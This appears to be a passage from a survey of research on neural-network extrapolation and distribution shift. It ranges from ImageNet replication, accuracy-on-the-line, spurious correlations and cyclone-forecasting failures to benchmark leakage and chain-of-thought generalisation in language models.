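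Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. These adversarial images produced larger features than normal ones, and outputs further from the constant. The researchers also tested a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards the average age when they blurred the photographs, but rose when they added speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

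### When to expect each behaviour

The two findings concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues make the input larger without changing its direction. Eventually the same units stay on and their outputs keep growing. Kang and colleagues change what the image shows but keep the pixel values within their usual limits, and their theoretical analysis covers only inputs up to a fixed size.

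When a network predicts an unlimited quantity from a few measurements, as many scientific models do, its outputs are therefore more likely to continue along a straight line. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about divergence to networks with unlimited outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network. For images and texts with unfamiliar content, outputs are more likely to drift towards the training average, unless the input contains something that strongly activates a learned feature. Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet predict when this drift will occur or how strong it will be.

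### Two rules that agree on the training range

The output of a ReLU network beyond its data may be a straight line, but the training pairs often can't show whether a straight line is correct. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues demonstrate this with the function sin(x) and the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial are almost the same. At x = π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 0.007. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 again, but the polynomial is about 796.

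Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on noise-free values of sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested it for x between π and 3π. They also trained the same architecture with sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x. The table also includes two pretrained models whose weights they left unchanged: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of numbers, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The error is the average absolute error as a percentage of the average size of the correct value, so a model that always output zero would score 100.

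| Model | Input | Error within the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | x | 0.3 | 155.9 |
| Tanh network | sin(x), cos(x) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2 | 226.2 |
| TabPFN | sin(x), cos(x) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TimesFM | earlier values only | – | 8.9 |
| TimesFM | earlier values, sin(x), cos(x) | – | 1.0 |

The periodic inputs work because they match inputs from the training data even when x is outside the training range. For example, x = 7 and x = 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72 have the same sine and cosine, so the network has effectively had training data for x = 7. One of the network's two periodic inputs is also the correct answer, so this demonstrates the principle but is not a practical method. Still, the error within the training range was the same with both kinds of input, so a held-out test there would not have shown which network would fail outside it.

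Aguilar and colleagues then trained the network on values of the polynomial, still with x as its only input. Outside the range, it followed neither function, with errors of 100.5 per cent against the polynomial and 154.3 per cent against the sine. The network trained on the sine had almost the same error against the sine. TimesFM continued both series as a sine wave. Its pretraining biased it towards waves, which helps with periodic series but produces misleading forecasts for others.

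Noise makes it harder still to choose between two candidate rules. Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies to two rules whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. One of them produced n independent measurements, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. For any test that uses these measurements to decide which rule it was, consider the probability of a correct decision when the first rule is true and when the second is true. The smaller of the two is at most

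Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, the term in brackets is 10 × 0.01/0.4 = 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. Even the best possible test therefore identifies the right rule only about 60 per cent of the time in the worse case, and guessing would achieve 50. Comparing training losses or held-out losses within the range is a test of this kind, so the same limit applies.

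With 10,000 measurements, the limit rises to 99.4 per cent, so more data can separate these two rules. If two rules agree exactly on the training range, ε is zero and the limit is 50 per cent for any n. For example, no number of frontal X-rays can separate two networks that agree on every frontal X-ray and disagree on every lateral one.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition doesn't explain the sine experiment, because without noise the data could in principle have separated the sine from the polynomial. In practice, the ambiguity still led to errors. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, to choose between periodic inputs, two sets of polynomial inputs and x itself. It chose the periodic inputs in 81.3 per cent of 300 trials and polynomials in the others. A comparison on labelled points just beyond the range was right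 every time.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on 1,881 planets with small orbits around other stars to predict the length of a planet's year from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star. Its error was 6.9 per cent on similar planets and 79.0 per cent on 481 planets with wider orbits. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of these quantities, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8 per cent on the wider orbits. A network with the same logarithms as inputs still had an error of 60.9 per cent, so accurate predictions for wider orbits required a model that continues in a straight line as well as suitable inputs.

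### Does a network have to match the true mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process for every admissible input, including inputs outside the range of the data. For x², a program that squares its input meets this condition, but a function made of straight segments does not, however small its error between −3 and 3.

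Rocha and colleagues' main evidence is that networks can succeed on |x|, a function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If the training data include the corner, a ReLU network recovers the function and extends it beyond the data with almost no error. The researchers reason that if failure came from too little data or too small a network, it should be roughly uniform across functions, but it disappears when the network can represent the rule exactly. The training data must also determine the whole rule. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data covering three teeth don't determine the other forty-seven.

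They apply the same criterion to rules about individuals. Some models learn a list of numbers for each person in a family tree and use them to predict who is whose grandparent. These models have no numbers for a person who was not in the training data, so they can't make predictions about that person, whereas the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" works for anyone. Neural networks can overcome this limit. Rocha and colleagues describe one that applied rules to new items because its designers kept the part that learns rules separate from the items themselves.

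Training may fail to find the right rule even when a network can represent it. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a unit that computes x + sin²(ax)/a, nicknamed Snake, and reported that networks of such units continued a sine wave well. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that these networks consistently failed to continue a set of benchmark signals correctly. In one test, they trained a single Snake unit on data generated by another with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs found the right value, and the rest settled at nearby wrong ones. This result is compatible with Rocha and colleagues' claim that a matching representation is necessary but not sufficient.

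Periodic inputs that only partly match the pattern in the data can reduce a network's error outside its training range, but they don't always do so. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a network periodic inputs with a frequency 10 per cent too low, its error outside the range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the right frequency and 0.554 for the raw inputs. In another test, providing correct periodic inputs for only some of four linked variables did more harm than good.

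Aguilar and colleagues' results on tissue images are stronger evidence against an all-or-nothing view. They trained a standard image network on slides from three hospitals to recognise tumours, then tested it on slides from another hospital that used different staining. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random tumour image higher than a random normal one, was 0.998 on images from the original hospitals and 0.754 on images from the new one. Converting all the images to a common staining raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984. This conversion doesn't seem to have made the network match the process that makes tissue cancerous, yet the network worked almost as well at the new hospital as at the original ones.

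Rocha and colleagues reply to such cases that their criterion concerns what a system computes, and that a high score on one particular shift doesn't show that the computation is exact. This reply defends their claim but also narrows it. A model that generalises in the sense of matching the true rule at any distance from its training data must, almost by definition, compute that rule. But if generalising means being accurate enough to be useful at a new hospital, the tissue images are a counterexample. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) treats extrapolation as a matter of degree and derives an upper bound on the error for two simpler kinds of model. Like Rocha and colleagues, it concludes that a model's built-in biases matter more for extrapolation than its fit within the range.

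Another objection is that supplying periodic inputs or a list of allowed formulas builds the answer into the method. Rocha and colleagues reply that every method depends on such choices, including a neural network's architecture, optimiser and starting weights. They argue that others can at least read and dispute an explicit list of formulas.

They describe their criterion as an argument from the pattern of successes and failures, "not a theorem", and list results that would refute it. One such result would be a network that can't represent the true process exactly, but whose accuracy on new kinds of input keeps improving, without slowing, as it gets more data or more weights.

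## Measured accuracy when the data changes

To measure how much accuracy a network loses when the data changes, researchers train it on data from one source, then test it on held-out examples from that source and on labelled examples from another. The second source may be a new hospital, camera or region, or the original test images with fog, blur or noise added by a program. In the mildest version, researchers try to build a second test set in exactly the same way as the first.

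### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals and labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals, then paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. They then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

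Every network did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5 to 44.0. The drops were between 11 and 14 percentage points on ImageNet and between 3 and 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two measured errors into three parts:

old test − new test = (old test − old source) + (old source − new source) + (new source − new test)

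Here "source" means the true error over the whole population from which a test set is drawn. The last part is chance variation from sampling, which is only about one percentage point for 10,000 images. The first part would be large if developers had tuned their networks to the old test images over years of competition. The newest networks should then have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less than the older ones. (This comparison would not detect a penalty of equal size for every network.) That leaves the middle part, a difference between the two sources that the researchers had tried hard to avoid.

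They tested this explanation by making two more versions from the same Flickr candidates. The networks' average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched version, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.73. It fell by 3.2 points on a version limited to images with a frequency of at least 0.7, which averaged 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on a version made of the most frequently selected images, which averaged 0.93. All three versions had correct labels, so accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on which pictures were included.

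Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace much of the original drop to noise in the selection frequencies. An image that half of all workers would pick can get eight votes out of ten by luck. Because Flickr searches return many weakly related pictures, matching on measured frequencies admits images whose true frequencies are lower. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. The networks were therefore less fragile than they had seemed, because part of the drop came from the new test set not matching the original as closely as intended. Still, when Recht and colleagues tested people on the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for networks, average human accuracy hardly changed.

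### Accuracy on the line

The networks' ranking was almost the same on both tests. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

This gives 71.8 per cent for the best network, close to the measured 72.2. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern under much larger changes, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers.

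Their plots show each model as a point, with its accuracy on held-out data from the training source on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the new source on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal has lost no accuracy, and a model's vertical distance below the diagonal is its loss. If the points fall close to a line, the first accuracy predicts the second, even if the loss is large. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

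| Training source | New source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained networks | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

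Miller and colleagues space their axes unevenly, converting each accuracy with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, which turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2. This stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain. In Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the best network's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent and the weakest's from 85.6 to 73.1. On the converted scale, both fell by about 0.45.

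Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that every image has a difficulty, that difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a network of skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the converted scale, this is a straight-line function of s. The same is true of any other test set, so different networks' accuracies on two test sets lie on a line when plotted against each other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every network's converted accuracy falls by the same amount, as on CIFAR-10. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all networks and that no image becomes harder as a network improves.

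For some changes of data, accuracy on the new data doesn't follow a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original data. On slides of lymph-node tissue from the Camelyon17 data set, networks with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, to 95 per cent at a new hospital. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Some methods estimate accuracy without labels by using a related regularity in how often networks agree with each other.

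### Effective robustness

If better networks do better everywhere, a high score on new data may only reflect a high score on the old data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract what the line predicts. For a network f with accuracy acc₁ on the standard test and acc₂ on the new one, the effective robustness is

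ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the new accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary network with standard accuracy x. By the ImageNet line above, a network with 80 per cent on the old test should get 68.6 on the new one. If it gets 71, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Techniques that protected networks against artificial noise and blur mostly gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. In one test, which scored a network on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than their ordinary counterparts. Their effective robustness was positive because their standard accuracy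 was so much lower. Positive effective robustness is therefore useful only if accuracy on the new data also rises.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three networks trained this way had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, but a fourth, trained on the same 300 million images as the third, had −0.2. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports in its overview of benchmarks that substantial gaps remain on the ten real-world data sets of the WILDS collection, even for methods that excel on artificial shifts.

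### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. If most training photographs of cows include grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, and may then misclassify a cow on a beach. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube could miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

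Suppose several networks rely on grass to different degrees, and the cows in the new photographs mostly stand on sand. The more a network relies on grass, the higher its accuracy on the old photographs and the lower its accuracy on the new ones, so the points on the plot slope downwards. Published plots almost always sloped upwards, which many researchers took as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) further supported this view. On seven image collections, carefully run ordinary training did as well as methods designed to generalise to new sources.

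*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) followed networks through training and found that accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. The researchers took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each, with ten random starts and between one and ten passes through the data. Among the versions of each network, further training tended to raise accuracy at the old hospitals and lower it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled the versions of all ten networks and kept only those with ten passes, as earlier studies had in effect done. Inverse patterns also appeared in four of five other data sets, including one that sorts research abstracts from different years into 172 categories. In such cases, a developer who keeps the version with the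 best held-out score would miss the best version for the new data.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, accuracy on the old and new sources rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the networks had memorised all of them, the networks that did better on the old source did worse on the new one. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, the upward trend remained but was weaker.

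Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network has to use features irrelevant to the task to fit a wrong label, and that a change in any of these features can then alter its answer. They prove that, under certain conditions on the model and the shift, a linear model's probability of error on a shifted input is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features it uses. More training data may not help, because if a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulation, a larger training set raised accuracy on data from the old source but lowered it on data from the new one.

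### Averages that hide a decline

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions that a shift must meet to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. It shows that when these conditions hold, the upward line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data disappears. Most popular benchmarks show the line, so by this argument they can't test for such reliance. The conference version recommends looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. This is a sound criticism of what the benchmarks measure, but it doesn't establish how often harmful shifts occur outside them.

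A second team, led by Salaudeen, found that the benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, which averaging had hidden. Suppose half of the new photographs show cows on grass and half show cows on sand. A better network raises accuracy on the grass photographs from 70 to 90 per cent but lowers it on the sand photographs from 60 to 50. Average accuracy still rises from 65 to 70, so the plot slopes upwards.

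In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without knowing in advance what defines them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. They then fixed the number of examples to select and used an optimisation program to give every example a weight between 0 and 1, adjusting the weights to minimise the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and their accuracy on the selected examples. They selected the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation on a different group.

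| Task and new source | New examples | Correlation on all | Selected subset | Correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Toxic online comments, different groups mentioned | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Wild animals, new camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 |

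For 50,000 of the X-rays, the correlation was −0.83. In the PACS collection, where the new source is sketches, only about 250 of 3,929 images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of a reasonable size, so the reversal isn't a side effect of using fewer examples. The reversal also held, though its strength changed, when the models used for selection and those used for testing had entirely different architectures. The selected subsets seem to have some medical meaning. Models that were better at reading chest X-rays overall were worse for patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. For the ordinary photographs, automatic descriptions of what the selected images had in common were less consistent.

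These correlations don't measure how much accuracy a group loses. A correlation of −0.96 could accompany a steep decline or a very slight one. Wrong labels in the test data could also contribute to the negative correlations, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the most frequently misclassified examples usually gave correlations near zero. For the chest X-rays, however, those examples gave correlations as strong as −0.44 at some subset sizes, so label errors may account for part of the effect there.

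Defenders of the trend can still say that it holds for average accuracy across many new sources, including the full versions of the data sets in the table. A developer who cares about average accuracy and has no labels from the new source has good reason to pick the network with the best held-out score. Defenders can also say that OODSelect uses the correct labels to search for the worst examples, and that few users will meet only those. But a clinic that specialises in lung disease might see almost nothing else, and the average over a general hospital would be the wrong figure for its patients.

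### Networks with broader training data

The line describes networks trained on one source, but many developers now start from a network pre-trained on a larger collection and continue training it on their own data. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pre-training on ImageNet improved accuracy on both old and new data. It moved networks further up the same line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but put them on a different line for the wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras at new angles but add little for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

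They also used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks were closer to the diagonal, as expected if part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from adapting to the old source. The networks were still below the diagonal, so the new images must also be somewhat harder for current networks.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Without further training, these models showed positive correlations on the same subsets where the other models had shown negative ones. The weakest correlation for each data set ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not call this robustness, because either the old and new images were both unfamiliar to the models, or both had been in the pre-training data, since many of these collections are public. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain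 Generalization* (2024) reports signs of such leakage from ImageNet pre-training, clearest when the test images resembled ImageNet and absent when they were very different. Prior exposure helps users whose images resemble the pre-training data, but it makes it hard to tell how a network would handle something truly absent from its training.

### Weather models without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by controlling the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and repeats this step for longer forecasts. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical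 model. A cyclone's strength can be measured by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

The researchers prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

- Full: all the data.
- No strong cyclones: without any moment at which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and a quarter of the data.
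- Random: without a random quarter of the data, but with every strong cyclone.
- No western Pacific: without strong cyclones in that ocean basin only.
- No North Atlantic: without strong cyclones in that basin only.

They trained five networks on each set, each from different starting weights, for 25 networks in all. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

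The full and random networks forecast these storms fairly well, though they underestimated the storms' strength. The random networks were missing just as much training data, so a smaller training set can't explain why the networks trained without strong cyclones failed. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, those networks had some skill at first, but in their forecasts intensification then slowed sharply near 988 hPa and pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken. Their outputs moved back towards the range of the training data, much as those in Kang and colleagues' experiments drifted towards a familiar constant.

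For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost every forecast from the full and random networks had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had the storm weakening at first and kept the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. These networks were about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of weaker cyclones, so the usual scores would not have shown the problem either.

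The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa at higher latitudes, but training on those storms did not help with strong tropical cyclones. Higher-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones depend on heat released by condensing water. The relation between wind and pressure also differs between the two.

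Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one basin predicted intensification for every test storm in that basin, and brought the pressure well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the network trained without strong cyclones there did about as well as the one trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain the location. A network can thus predict a storm without precedent in one ocean if its training data contain storms with similar physics elsewhere.

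They also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure force in a cyclone approximately balances the forces due to the wind's rotation and the Earth's:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is a constant that depends on latitude. The ERA5 storms satisfy this balance. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the full networks violated it about as badly as forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones. The full networks predicted strong storms without reproducing the law, so enforcing it might not have helped the other networks predict them. Sun and colleagues expect similar models to fail in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, and only on cyclones.

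Newer evaluations have mixed results. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not when cyclones made rare sudden turns. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study by Zhongwei Zhang and others in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models. It also cites a follow-up by Sun and colleagues that applies the idea of transfer between regions to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

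*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports more favourable results from tests of three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system on a score for probabilistic forecasts, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than worldwide. This is compatible with the removal experiment, because these models' training data still included strong cyclones.

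Developers who want to train a model on storms that have not yet occurred would have to create the examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and use gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that lead a forecasting model to a chosen extreme outcome. They turned Hurricane Fiona (2022), which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They propose such storms as synthetic training data, among other uses.

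## Language models and inputs unlike their training text

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In each training pair, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or part of a word), so an ordinary document supplies thousands of pairs without anyone labeling it. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, then adjust it with worked examples or with rewards for good answers.

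It is harder to tell that a question is unlike the training text than to tell that an X-ray comes from a new hospital. Most developers don't publish the text they used, and exact wording is a poor guide. Six letters alone can form 308,915,776 strings, so almost any question of a few sentences is new word for word, however ordinary it is. The support of the training distribution, meaning all the texts it could produce, doesn't help much either, because a source as broad as the web has some tiny probability of producing almost any text.

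It is more useful to ask what is new about the question. Take a school problem about the price of four boxes of pencils. If the training text contained the problem and its solution, the model can answer from memory. If it contained the same problem about notebooks, the question is a near copy, and the model only has to substitute a word. A version with a discount and a currency conversion may combine familiar steps in an order that no training document contains. A new kind of task needs a step that the training text never demonstrates. A model could be reliable on near copies and useless on new combinations, and a single test score covering both would not show the difference.

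### Leaked test items

Many tests for language models are public, so their questions and answers spread across the web and into training text. Researchers call this benchmark leakage. Leakage means the test is no longer independent of the training data, so it is no longer held out. Developers can also train on material that resembles the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a student for a college entrance exam.

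Researchers can expose leakage by changing the names and numbers in the items or adding an irrelevant sentence. A model that works the problem out should do about as well as before, while one that relies on memory should do worse. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites several such studies, in which distracting phrases or altered symbols substantially reduced accuracy.

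Another option is to write new items of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems and matched them to the originals on the number of steps, how many people could solve them, and other measures. Without this matching, the new problems might have been harder, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost very little. These figures are out of date, since the models are more than two years old and school arithmetic no longer challenges current ones, but the same comparison would still work on a newer model and a harder test.

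Test designers can also keep their items secret. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues assembled 240 real freelance projects, published ten and kept the other 230 private for scoring. Nobody can find the project descriptions with a search engine. Some of the finished human work is online, so the researchers supply a list of websites to block during the test.

### Reasoning in a language with two operations

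None of these methods shows what else was in the training text. Zhao and colleagues knew every training pair because they trained their language models from scratch on an artificial language. They did this to test whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, still works when the task changes.

The inputs are strings of letters. Operation R replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Operation S moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each task, the model has to apply two given operations in order, writing the intermediate string and then the answer. For APPLE with R followed by S, the correct output is NCCYR and then CCYRN.

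The models got every chain completely right on tasks that combined the operations as in training. When training covered only R followed by R, they got no chain right on tasks that included S. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on tasks where the models had practised each operation but not the combination.

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
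| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100 | 0.01 |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100 | 0.01 |
| RS | SR | 0 | 100 |
| SR | RS | 0 | 100 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors in the second row to the most similar training task. Two shifts of 13 places add up to 26, so the answer to RR should be the original string. The models performed the first R correctly but then continued as if the task were RS, which for APPLE gives CCYRN. The last two rows show right answers reached by wrong steps. R and S produce the same final string in either order, so a model that carried out RS instead of SR still got the right answer, and checking only the answers would not have revealed the mistake.

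Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or dropped letters to reach four. Models trained only on tasks with a certain number of steps did well on that number and failed on others. To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Insertions reduced performance the most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations reduced it much more than changes to the surrounding words. The pattern was similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights.

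Further training quickly fixed the models' failures on new tasks, though only about 150 in every million training examples showed the new task. This suggests that the models already had most of what they needed for it.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If no loss can exceed B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training pairs and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of pairs. Δ reaches its maximum of 1 when the two distributions have no pairs in common. That is the case for strings of four and five letters, and equally for strings of four and fifty. The bound is then more than 2B, although the loss can't exceed B anyway, so it allows failure without predicting it. The last term is also a problem,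 because it holds only for a network fixed in advance. For the networks that memorised random labels, the formula would give an error below 1 per cent instead of about 90. The case for the paper's conclusion therefore rests on its experiments.

The main objection to the experiments is that the training data had so little variety. Two operations give only four combinations, and a model trained on three of them can get a perfect training score by memorising three routines, so training does little to favour the general rule of doing whatever the second name calls for. Ordinary text, by contrast, describes a vast number of operations in many different orders. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate badly when their training data leave out some directions, which suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their language lacks the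 richness of natural text. They repeated the tests on two models pre-trained on ordinary text, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, after further training on the puzzles, and found similar trends. But that further training was just as narrow, and both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier failures on less artificial tasks. Kaya Stechly and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models did not generalise in planning problems, and Parshin Shojaee and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy on puzzles collapsed beyond a certain complexity. Both results are dated and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

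### Learning from examples or from rewards

The models in the letter experiments were trained to reproduce complete correct outputs token by token. This method is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the model already has some training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answer, a program or person scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether this difference affects performance when the rules change.

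One task is a card game in which the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the question included the new rule. With a jack and three twos, for example, 10 × 2 + 2 + 2 is correct under the old rule. Under the new rule the same calculation gives 26, and a correct answer is (11 + 2/2) × 2.

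The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had one version described in words and one that used images.

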